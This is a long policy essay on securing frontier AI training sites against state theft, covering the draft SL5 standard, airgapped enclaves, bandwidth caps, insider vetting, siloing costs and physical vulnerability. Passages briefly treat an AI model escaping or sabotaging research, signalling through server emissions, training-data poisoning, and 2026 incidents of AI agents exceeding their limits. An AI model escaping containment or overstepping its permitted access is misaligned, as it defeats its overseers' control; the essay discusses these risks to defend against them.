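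Host countries are subject to US rules. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the buyer is an American company, which must report monthly instead. The US Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. On 23 November it blacklisted Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore accused of helping China obtain restricted chips, and six other Southeast Asian companies. That month, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres in the country would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

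The rules can also change after a host has approved a site and a bank has financed it. The same November rule formally abolished a system that sorted countries into tiers, which the government had published in January 2025 but never enforced. Data centres that already provide a lot of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that delays or refusals could reduce a site's revenue and the value of a loan's collateral.

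Countries that host American data centres, and their allies, would also be affected if the United States sealed off its best models. Conner lists as an open question whether the administration's framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a country could supply the land and electricity for American AI and still be unable to use the newest version. It would also bear some of the military risk, since attackers have already struck data centres in the Gulf, and allies that had promised to defend it could be drawn into a conflict. A host can demand access to the models in exchange for permits and electricity, though this is easier before the chips arrive than afterwards.

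## Can a training site be secured against a leading state?

The leading American companies are far from able to stop a top-priority state operation. In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. Its sources were two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that they had not fully reached SL3. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart similarly put most frontier companies between SL2 and SL3, and thought a few might be starting on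 SL4.

Thiergart is also the lead author of the most detailed public plan for closing the gap, the first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026). It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The plan offers a believable way to stop someone sending the weights out over a network. It does much less to protect methods that researchers carry in their heads, and the draft lists several unsolved problems.

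The draft is meant for a company that is close to automating its own AI research and so depends less on selling access to its models. Unlike RAND's scale, it also aims to stop rivals from tampering with a model or interrupting the work. It treats an AI model that tries to escape or sabotage research as another kind of insider, but this version has no measures specific to that danger.

### An airgapped network with enclaves inside it

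The whole project runs on an airgapped network called the SL5 Network. A hacker abroad therefore has no outside connection to attack, and has to recruit an insider or tamper with equipment before it arrives.

The network can still cover several cities. A researcher in San Francisco could work on machines in another state if the office is also a guarded, shielded room. Encryption devices protect the line between the two sites. The document requires at least two in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the traffic.

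The weight enclaves are inside this network and hold the machines that work directly with the weights of the most capable models. Staff train, run and fine-tune those models there, and study their inner workings. An enclave runs only tested and cryptographically signed software, and its chips must reject anything without a valid signature. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside it. These rules protect against an intruder or a dishonest employee who reaches the enclave and tries to run a program that copies the weights.

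The rest of the SL5 Network has looser rules. An AI model inside an enclave can design an experiment and write the code for it, but the code runs on a confined machine outside the enclave, so the model never runs untested code next to its own weights.

A hardware limit at the enclave's boundary caps how much data can leave each second. The cap holds even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft, but it is useful only if the weights are much larger than the useful output that has to leave. To stay under the limit, the enclave could remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or summarize results before they leave. It could also send out only an outline of an experiment, for a weaker model outside to carry out.

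### The building, the staff and the suppliers

Much of the proposed physical design comes from the American rules for SCIFs. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorized person. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden.

The building also needs shielding and a filtered power supply to contain the signals that computers give off. Servers that handle the protected weights go in shielded racks that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. The drafters think an AI model could communicate by varying the emissions of the servers it runs on, and the racks would make this harder too. Cables that carry an enclave's traffic out of the protected area need hardened, alarmed conduits even if the data is encrypted.

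Staff have five levels of access. Only those at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights also need two people, each of whom might hold part of a cryptographic key. Requiring two people protects against a single spy or disgruntled employee, but not against two who work together. The company rescreens its most trusted staff every 13 months and monitors them most closely.

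To catch equipment that was tampered with before it arrived, the operator has to check its suppliers and their subcontractors, X-ray or otherwise inspect critical parts, and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. The operator also holds new training data from outside in a separate staging area until automated tools have screened it, and people review what the tools flag.

### What a bandwidth cap can protect

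The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets no figure for the bandwidth cap, which depends on the size of the model and how long the operator wants stealing it to take. If the weights take up 10 terabytes and the operator wants the theft to take at least 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cap can be at most about 1.3 megabytes a second. At that rate, a 1-kilobyte description of an insight would still cross the link in less than a thousandth of a second.

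The table shows what happens at tighter caps. The last column assumes that a token takes up four bytes.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send 10 terabytes of weights | Time to send a 1-kilobyte insight | Model output the link can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 megabytes a second | 90 days | 0.8 milliseconds | 320,000 tokens a second |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 3 years | 10 milliseconds | 25,000 tokens a second |
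| 1 kilobyte a second | 317 years | 1 second | 250 tokens a second |

Ninety days may not be enough, because an SL5 attacker can keep going for years. The operator has to notice the leak in time or rely on the model becoming outdated. A cap of 0.1 megabytes a second would protect the model for about three years, but it would restrict legitimate work. If each copy of a model writes 50 tokens a second, the link can carry the output of 500 copies. A company running 100,000 copies as automated researchers would have to keep 99.5% of their output inside the enclave.

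The operator would also have to lower the cap if models became smaller. Dean expects the weight files of frontier models to grow until early 2027 and then shrink as AI research makes the models more efficient. At 1.3 megabytes a second, sending out a 1-terabyte file would take nine days.

No practical bandwidth cap protects insights. Sending the weights over the slowest link in the table would take three centuries, but an insight could be sent in a second. RAND identifies 44 ways of attacking insights, compared with 38 for weights.

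Dean's forecast therefore sets separate tests for protecting weights and secrets. A project protects its weights against a given class of attacker if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal them within two months. To protect its secrets, it must have a 95% chance of keeping the attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the month's 10 most important kilobytes. Capping a link at 1.3 megabytes a second would be enough to pass the weights test for theft over that link, but it wouldn't help the project pass the secrets test.

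For secrets, the number of people who know them matters more. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the American staff with access to them are leaking to the rival, and that this rises to 1% in 2026. He bases the starting figure roughly on the Manhattan Project. If each person has an independent 0.5% chance of being a spy, a group of 1,000 almost certainly contains at least one. The chance is 63% for a group of 200 and 39% for a group of 100. To be 95% sure of having no spy, the company could tell only ten people.

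Siloing makes that target less extreme, because a project can have one spy and still pass Dean's test if no one person knows more than a kilobyte of the important material. Even so, he expects the American project in his scenario to reach the highest security level for secrets only in 2028, after it has moved its researchers, added airgaps and used AI to watch its staff.

### Why the design favours one large site

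Each weight enclave must be in a single facility. A company can have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network, and it must use encrypted physical media for any transfer that exceeds the cap.

The chips in a training run exchange results continually, so in practice these rules confine an ordinary run to one enclave. A company with five sites of 200,000 H100-equivalents each might use all one million chips in a single run if it had fast links between the sites and software that could handle the distance. Under the draft, its largest ordinary run would use 200,000 chips unless it put them all in one place. A government that wanted the largest possible run at SL5 would therefore have to pool its chips and also place them together.

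The Chinese zone in *AI 2027* follows the same reasoning, but here the reasoning comes from people designing for American companies, who would like to find a way around it. They suggest that sites could train separately for a day and then exchange their updates by courier. This might suit reinforcement learning, in which copies of a model attempt many tasks and the successful attempts guide the next update. Ten terabytes fit on one large hard disk, so a courier could deliver in a day what the capped link would take 90 days to send. If the sites worked for 24 hours and then stood idle for six while the disks travelled, they would lose a fifth of their time. They could keep working during the delivery, but with outdated weights. The designers call the idea speculative and accept that training across several sites may be infeasible.

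Only the training run has to be in one place. Offices, weaker models and most experiments can be elsewhere on the SL5 Network. Other enclaves can run the finished model, because a courier only has to deliver each new version once.

The pressure to concentrate training would ease if someone could show that a long-distance link was safe. The draft leaves open whether even several encryption devices in a row would be enough against a leading state, and it requests evidence. Later, in December 2026, the NSA said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to Daily Sabah. If the discoveries affect the encryption the draft relies on, they weaken the case for long links between enclaves, as well as the security of lines to remote offices and of disks in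 transit.

### Why a finished model is easier to guard

A site that only runs a finished model, which is called inference, is simpler to protect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes an SL5 design for such sites. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which are hardware links that carry data in only one direction, so that nobody can send commands back along an outgoing line. Engineers would also use formal verification on the rules by which the parts exchange data, which means proving mathematically that the design behaves as specified in every case, rather than only in the cases someone thought to test.

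RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, but it now thinks "proven technologies" are enough to build these sites today. Much of the change is probably due to the narrower task, since the design accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Its next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the claim that proven technologies are enough still has to be tested.

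Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, which examines how to protect an AI data centre from a state. They settled on a custom-built site for users who would tolerate delays and interruptions, with fixed software, no networking and as few people as possible. They found that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefits.

Those choices suit a finished model much better than one in training. A finished model's weights enter the site once and never need to leave, whereas a training run keeps saving new checkpoints that staff may have to move or examine. A formal proof applies only to the exact design that engineers checked, so it is practical for software that stays the same for a year, but a training team that changes its code every day would have to keep repeating the work. Training also takes in huge amounts of outside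 data, any of which might permanently change the model, while a malicious question to a finished model can mislead it but does not alter its weights.

The site still has to let answers out, and a one-way outgoing link could carry model weights as well as text. So the site needs a cap on outgoing data or some other check on what leaves.

A secure inference site also protects only its own copy of the weights, a limit it shares with the Pentagon's plan for classified data. A government might still build the inference site first to prevent tampering or to protect the questions its staff ask, but doing so would not keep the model secret until the training site was equally secure.

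### Problems the drafters have not solved

Private companies can't investigate their staff as thoroughly as a government can. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, employees fill in a form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and the company checks it against records it can lawfully obtain. The standard leaves open whether this is enough against a top-priority state operation, how to screen foreign staff equally well, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring it proposes. Companies can't easily use government clearances instead. Thiergart considers the process too slow for the AI industry, which also depends on many engineers who aren't American citizens.

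The draft lets a company's own security chief certify that a building meets the standard. This avoids waiting for government inspectors, but the drafters question how much assurance self-certification gives.

Incoming data may be a harder problem. An attacker can plant text or code that looks harmless but changes how a model behaves after training on it. An airgap doesn't prevent this, because the operator brings the data in deliberately. The drafters require screening but admit that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers and that a full solution needs research breakthroughs.

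Current AI chips also lack some of the necessary security features. The drafters want each chip to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the server around it or physically attacks the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chipmakers do not design against physical attacks. Chipmakers have to add the missing features before they finalize a design, which takes years. Without them, an operator depends more heavily on guards, locked rooms and the honesty of its staff.

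Signed programs that are each safe might still leak data when someone runs them in a particular order. One proposed defense is for chips to accept only approved sequences of operations. Another is for operators to combine the operations into larger programs and verify each program as a whole. It is unclear whether either method can handle the work done in an enclave.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and officials which areas of AI security most need progress. The top ten include chips that protect data while it is being processed, a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights, and formal verification. Several of the authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from such recommendations, but the list is consistent with what the SL5 drafters say about their own design.

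### How soon, and with whose help

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, because six months is enough only if a company already has the right building, chips and vetted staff.

OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive said in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors by itself. If either forecast is right, the protection could arrive after the models that most need it. Thiergart said in 2025 that the work was probably about three years late, though she thought it could still make attacks much more expensive. She also doubted that any system could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, and saw containment as a way to gain time.

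Dean reports anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops, taken before his forecast came out in April 2025. The polls showed a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and a consensus that companies would probably need government help to reach SL5. There was somewhat less agreement that reaching SL5 would take top-priority help and more than six months. Workshop attendees may worry about theft more than most security professionals do. However, Gekker and colleagues also conclude that threats from states exceed what any one company can handle. The most important item on their list is a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, which suggests that their experts would not rely on defences alone.

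A government can help by sharing classified warnings about who is attacking and how, and by investigating staff more deeply. The NSA certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the one in the draft, and the US has a programme of trusted chip factories, but both are available only to the government and its contractors.

As Forethought noted, a government can give several companies such help, or require them to have good security, without merging them. Gupta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former senior White House and NSA official, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and should be required to. The polls are therefore better evidence for government involvement than for a single national project.

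### The public record of theft

No one had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report does mention break-ins at leading AI companies, including one that reached Microsoft's email systems.

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies based in China of using large-scale distillation to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation does not require access to a model's weights. The Financial Times report in December was about how well OpenAI and Anthropic could resist an attack, and it gave no confirmed case of stolen weights.

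It is hard to know how reassuring this is. A company may never notice that a file has been copied, because the original stays in place, and a company that does notice has reasons to keep quiet. Rivals may also not yet have made a top-priority attempt, because distillation and open-weight models already give them much of what they want. In that case, current defences have never faced the kind of attack that SL5 is meant to stop, and the first such attack may target a model too valuable for its owner to release.

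## How much isolation slows research

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much an airgap or strict siloing slows a frontier AI company. No such company has said publicly that it does its research that way, so outsiders have had nothing to measure. The best substitutes are a draft set of rules, the opinions of security experts, the Manhattan Project and two statistical studies of older restrictions on knowledge.

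An airgap slows work because software and data arrive late, outside tools stop working, code waits for review and staff may have to move. Siloing keeps people from talking to each other, so teams repeat work others have done, nobody combines ideas that belong together, and mistakes take longer to find. It also reduces the number of people eligible for the job. A government could accept the slowdown from an airgap and still decide that siloing would slow research too much.

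### What an airgap costs

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would slow researchers in the weight enclaves far more than others. It bans interactive coding there, so each time they changed a few lines of code, they would have to wait for the change to be tested and signed before seeing the result.

Engineers looking for the fault in a failing training run normally work by trial and error, as do researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. If a search takes ten attempts, each depending on the last, it takes less than two hours at ten minutes an attempt. It takes a working week if testing and signing add half a working day to each attempt (the draft gives no figure). Interpretability is partly safety research, so isolation could slow safety work more than most other work.

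The looser rules outside the enclaves let people build and test prototypes quickly, with code that hasn't passed full human review. The slowdown therefore depends on how much of the work requires access to the protected weights. Suppose enclave work takes five times as long as before. If that work used to take up 2% of a project's working time, the whole project takes 8% longer, and its pace falls by about 7%. If it used to take up 10%, the project takes 40% longer, and its pace falls by about 29%. The loss would be smaller if people had other useful work to do while they waited.

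Screening outside data also causes delays because it covers everything a model might read, including test questions, images and code. Stricter filters catch more sabotage but also delay more harmless material, and the draft proposes the strictest filters for training data and the code that runs the infrastructure.

A laboratory can plan for much of this delay, for example by keeping its own copy of public software libraries and updating it every week. Live sources are harder to replace. To train a model to search the web, a laboratory would have to build an imitation of the web inside the network, and the model might learn habits that work only in the imitation.

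Losing access to outside tools matters most to companies that depend on them. At the fourth of RAND's five security levels for insights, staff who work with sensitive insights may not use AI coding assistants that send data to an outside vendor. A frontier company could instead run its own model inside the airgap.

Moving would be less disruptive than it sounds, at least for protecting weights, because the SL5 network can include offices in other cities. But researchers couldn't work from home or join video calls from a secure office.

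Money can reduce most of these delays. A company can hire more reviewers, automate more tests and build better local tools.

### What siloing costs

Research slowed by siloing is harder to speed up with money, because siloing works by keeping useful information from people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still make siloing the central principle of their RAND study on protecting insights.

The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely in their own time. The experts rated how feasible each method of theft was for each class of attacker, and how well the defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find defences that were too weak or stronger than necessary, then adjusted their security levels. They also read the published literature and interviewed eight experts at length.

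Only one of the 20 people had expertise in AI research. Most of the others worked in security engineering, security management, hardware security or human espionage. The group was therefore better able to judge what would stop spies than how much the defences would slow research.

Their reasoning starts from how easily insights spread. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Engineers need such ideas for their work, so a company can only limit how many people and machines hold each idea, and how many ideas each person or machine holds.

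In a hypothetical but ordinary case, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data, wants to know how another team's secret training recipe performs with different data mixtures.

| Security level | How Dr. Chen gets an answer | What a thief in her team's systems could get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She reads the recipe in the other team's files | The whole recipe |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | The summary |
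| 3 | The recipe's owner approves a summary with the sensitive details removed, and software logs the transfer | The reduced summary |
| 4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark and moves between separately encrypted systems | The reduced summary, in a form that investigators can trace |
| 5 | An administrative office passes on her request, two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and someone hands it over on a disk | The reduced summary, with no network route to the other team |

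Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say how long each step takes, but research seldom stops at one question. If each answer takes a week and Dr. Chen needs four rounds, she waits a month for something she could have settled in a morning. At level 5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and she wouldn't have asked about it if nobody had told her it existed.

The two highest levels also restrict people's lives. At level 4, staff may work remotely only from approved offices and need permission for some foreign travel. They must report relationships that someone could use to pressure them, and the company reviews their papers and social media posts. People in sensitive jobs must take holidays so that a stand-in might notice misconduct.

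At level 5, nobody can work on the protected insights remotely, and staff may have to live at or near the site. Only people with government clearance or an equivalent can access particular insights, and the study gives the example of a group limited to cleared "U.S. persons". The AI industry depends on foreign engineers, as Thiergart notes, and that limit would exclude many of them. People with access to the most sensitive compartments may belong to only one compartment or a group of closely related ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to be particularly difficult in AI, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

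The experts agreed that strong security measures would seriously disrupt research, and those who stressed the disruption generally didn't deny the need for security. They disagreed about whether the insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption. The answer could differ from one insight to the next, because some give an advantage for only weeks before someone else finds them, while others stay valuable for years. A company that siloed everything would disrupt its research just as much to protect insights that others were about to find.

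### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the usual precedent for a secret national AI project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what their job required. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he calls this rule the heart of security and says it also made people more efficient by making them "stick to their knitting". Most of the workers in the project's factories didn't learn what they were making until the United States dropped the first atomic bomb on Japan.

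Scientists complained from the start. Edward Condon, the deputy director of the Los Alamos laboratory, resigned in 1943 after a few weeks. In his resignation letter, he compared working under the rules to doing an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind one's back.

Scientists at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, shared information more freely than Groves wanted. New scientists heard lectures on the whole problem in April 1943. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, then set up a regular colloquium where scientific staff from different groups heard about one another's work. Groves objected but gave way. The project had strict barriers between its sites but allowed fairly free discussion among the scientists at Los Alamos.

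The physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy affected less senior staff in *Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 lecture. The army had recruited bright, technically able young men and put them to work on IBM calculating machines without telling them why. Feynman took over the group, and Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain what the work was for. The men began inventing better methods and working at night without supervision. They had finished three problems in nine months before the explanation, and they finished nine in three months after it, nine times the earlier rate.

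Feynman's figure is striking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of siloing, because the group also had a new leader and had learned to run several problems through the machines at once. He was also telling the story thirty years later and may have embellished it. Much of the change he describes came from the motivation of learning what the work was for. AI researchers already know what they are building, but siloing might still slow them by depriving them of technical details.

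In a more relevant story from the lecture, the physicist Emilio Segrè visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and found that its staff planned to store enriched uranium in a way that could start a chain reaction. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought smaller amounts were safe. They didn't know that far less uranium is dangerous when dissolved in water, because water slows neutrons. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the physics, and the plant's engineers changed their designs. Siloing had hidden the mistake from the people best able to recognize it. In an AI project, the equivalent might be a team that keeps using corrupted data because the people who would recognize the fault never see it.

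Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its isolation. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, gave a separate account that Soviet scientists could compare with it. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied sketches of parts. He later testified that he had learned the laboratory's purpose from his wife, who had heard it from the people recruiting him. At Oak Ridge, George Koval checked radiation levels, a job that took him through much of the plant. Researchers identified a fifth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

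The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design, which spies had stolen. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. The spies therefore sped up the work, but the Soviet Union also needed its own scientists, factories and uranium.

Dean assumes that 0.5% of staff leak, a rate based loosely on the project's 1,000 most important employees. That would be five people, the number named here. The match is rough because the five include a machinist and a radiation technician, who might not count among the top thousand.

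Nobody can say how much faster or slower the Manhattan Project would have been under different rules, because it happened only once. Its work was also easier to divide than AI research. A factory could enrich uranium without knowing how a bomb would compress plutonium, whereas a change in training data can alter which training method works best. An AI project modelled on Los Alamos would have strong security against outsiders and free discussion inside. This would avoid much of the slowdown from siloing, but a single well-placed spy could learn a great deal.

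### Measured effects of cutting off knowledge

Government restrictions on knowledge have also affected thousands of inventors or scientists at once, which lets economists compare those who were hit hard with those who were not.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studied secrecy orders that the US patent office issued during the Second World War. The office imposed them on more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in every 25 filed, on subjects including radar, codes and synthetic materials. Applicants under an order couldn't get a patent or disclose the invention, and disclosure could be punished with up to two years in prison. Any one of four government agencies could trigger an order, but all four had to agree before the office lifted it.

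In November 1945 the government lifted nearly all the remaining secrecy orders at once, so a patent application filed in 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 came out within months. Gross combined patent records with archival records of 8,475 of the secret applications. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which the government kept secret after the war.

Companies that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Gross notes that some companies, especially those outside the wartime research effort, temporarily stopped patenting altogether. Large companies suffered less. Later inventors cited patents less often if the patents had been secret for a long time, and Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing.

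*Fact of the Week* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites an earlier draft of the study, which found that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940. The difference roughly indicates how much several extra years of secrecy reduced citations to the older patents, though inventions from the two years may have differed in other ways.

The secrecy worked. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents seldom appeared in other patents or the wider literature until the war ended.

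The 13% is a loss of citations, so it isn't an estimate of how much isolation would slow AI research. It does suggest what happens when one team can't build on another's discovery. The loss inside an AI project could be larger, because its most valuable methods are useful to almost every team. It could also be smaller, because a project manager can tell a siloed team about a method it needs, whereas wartime inventors often didn't know what they were missing. Some researchers would probably also leave a secret project for work they can publish, similar to the wartime shift to other fields.

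The First World War is a broader case. It cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in Germany and the other Central powers, and a boycott kept them apart after the fighting ended. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger show in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* that scientists cited less recent research from abroad after 1914, and that the titles of their papers became less similar. They also compare scientists who had relied on leading foreign research with those who had relied on leading domestic research. The war disrupted both groups, so the comparison helps separate the effect of losing foreign research from the war's other effects.

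Afterwards, scientists who had relied on foreign work produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. Schwarz and his co-authors find that productivity fell twice as much among scientists who relied on the top 1% of research as among those who relied on the top 3%, and the most prolific scientists lost the most.

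An airgap wouldn't have the same effect, because an isolated laboratory can still bring in published papers on a disk. Siloing comes closer. A company would restrict access to its best insights first, and the study suggests that losing those would harm its researchers' work the most. A national project that merged several companies might recover some of the loss, since its members could read work that the companies had hidden from one another, but siloing its staff would undo much of that benefit.

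### Whether automated research makes siloing cheap

Siloing would slow research much less if AI systems did most of the work. Dean's security forecast for *AI 2027* relies on this. He expects about 2,000 people at the leading American company to have authorized access to more than a tenth of its most important recent secrets through 2026. He then expects government involvement and automated research to let the company cut that number to 200 in 2027, and to about 100 by the end of that year.

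The other 1,900 people no longer need access because AI systems have taken over their work. Thousands of copies of a model could share ideas inside a sealed network while very few people saw them. Dean still thinks at least one spy or coerced employee would probably remain among the 200. He predicts that this person would lose access in the cut to 100, but that is a guess about one imagined individual. At his peak compromise rate of 1%, a group of 100 would contain one spy on average.

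The forecast also assumes automation that doesn't exist yet. A company that cut off 90% of its researchers before AI could replace them would lose most of its human expertise. OpenAI expects automated researchers only by 2028. Governments are most likely to demand siloing in the years just before then, when models are already valuable and people still do much of the work.

AI systems that do research can also undo the siloing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with broad access might reveal information to employees who aren't allowed to see it. A company could prevent this by giving each copy of the assistant access to only one compartment, but the copies would then miss connections between compartments, just as people do. If the company let the copies see everything, anyone who could question them freely might learn as much as a senior researcher knows. The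 company would also have few people left who knew enough to check the AI's work.

Automated researchers also depend heavily on tools, meaning software that a model operates, such as a browser or a program that runs code. This became clear in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after incidents in which AI agents exceeded their limits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they used tools.

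OpenAI stopped the work instead of moving it to a sealed environment, which suggests that it had none ready with everything its models needed, or didn't trust the one it had. The pauses don't show how much of the work needed the internet, because OpenAI defined tool use broadly and many of the tools may have been inside the company. They also don't show how fast a laboratory could work once it had adapted to an airgap. A two-week stoppage is 4% of a year, and a well-isolated site might have avoided it.

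With automation, siloing people could therefore slow research less, while an airgap could slow it more. A human researcher behind an airgap can keep working by reading imported papers, but an AI agent that has learned to use live websites and outside services needs a replacement for each of them.

### When a slowdown is worth it

Suppose that hardening lowers the chance of theft over the next 12 months from 50% to 20%, and that a theft would shorten the leader's lead by six months. Hardening then preserves 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 months of lead on average. A 15% slowdown over 12 months would also shorten the lead by 1.8 months, so hardening leaves the leader further ahead on average if it slows research by less than 15%.

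All these numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Largest slowdown worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Original example | 15% |
| Theft costs 3 months of lead | 7.5% |
| Theft costs 12 months of lead | 30% |
| Hardening lowers the chance of theft only to 40% | 5% |
| The period is 24 months, with the same total chances of theft | 7.5% |
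| The period is 24 months, with the same chances in each year | About 10% |
| Moving the staff stops all work for the first month | About 7% |
| The rival loses half a month for every month the leader loses | 30% |

The last row describes a rival that copies the leader and so slows down with it.

An airgap and siloing need separate calculations. Suppose the airgap lowers the chance of theft from 50% to 30% and slows research by 5%, so it saves 1.2 months and loses 0.6. Siloing then lowers the chance from 30% to 20% but slows research by another 10%, so it saves 0.6 months and loses 1.2. Together, the two measures save 1.8 months and lose 1.8. A government that looked only at the total would see no net benefit from hardening, although the airgap alone would have gained it 0.6 months.

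With different numbers, siloing could be the better choice. An airgap does little to protect secrets that people can remember, so siloing might prevent more of the damage if the rival mainly wanted methods. Siloing would also slow research less if the company applied it only to a few long-lasting insights and let researchers discuss the rest.

The weight enclaves could use up the whole 15% by themselves. If work there took five times as long, a project would reach that limit if tasks that originally made up about 4% of its working time had to be done inside them. The drafters' decision to allow looser rules outside the enclaves therefore matters a great deal.

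A leading country with spare chips might also use them to make up some of the lost time. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a company that lost 15% of a year's algorithmic progress would need about 18% more computing power to compensate. After two years of such losses, it would need 39% more. Extra chips can't replace an idea that nobody had because two researchers never met, but they allow more experiments, and the leading country has more chips than its rivals.

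## Whether one large site is easier to destroy

Putting chips in one place leaves fewer perimeters to guard, but it also gives an attacker who only wants to destroy them a single target. Suppose a country keeps 40% of its AI-relevant compute at one site and a rival disables that site with a single strike. If the country had spread the same chips evenly over eight sites, the strike would have disabled only 5% of its compute, and the rival would need eight successful strikes to do as much damage.

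Air defences can make up for this, because a country with one site can put all of them there. Suppose the rival launches eight attacks, either all at one site or one at each of eight sites, and any attack that gets through disables the site it hits. The percentages of attacks stopped are invented.

| | One site with 40% | Eight sites with 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of losing nothing | 43% | 0.4% |
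| Chance of losing the full 40% | 57% | 0.4% |
| Average loss of national compute | 23% | 20% |

The average losses are close, but the country with one site risks losing everything at once. If its defences stopped 95% of attacks, its average loss would fall to 13%, and concentrating would then have the lower average loss.

Dispersal also limits the size of the country's training runs, even if nobody attacks. Under the draft SL5 rule that keeps an ordinary training run inside one facility, the country with eight sites could never train a model on more than 5% of its compute.

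### What an attacker can break

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that losing the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, so an attacker doesn't have to reach the chips. All the halls on a campus may share this equipment, in which case one hit on it can stop them all.

The grid connection is the site's outermost weak point. According to Brookings, getting a new connection can take years in parts of the United States. Repairing a broken line to an existing site should be much quicker. Some developers avoid the wait for a connection by building a power plant beside the data centre. The site then depends less on the grid, but the plant is another target, and turbines are in short supply.

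Transformers, which convert the grid's high voltage for use on the site, are probably harder to replace than power lines. No public study seems to give a replacement time for the transformers at a large AI site. The closest figure comes from a head of security, who told Harris and Harris that repairing key equipment would take six months to a year.

The densest racks of AI chips need liquid cooling. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) estimates that the New Carlisle site would use about 458,000 litres of water an hour, based on its size early in the year. (The table omits "an hour", but the arithmetic only works as an hourly rate.) Spare pumps are easy to store, but a damaged cooling plant could take months to rebuild. Older data centres often can't take over the site's computing work because they weren't designed for liquid cooling or such heavy electrical loads.

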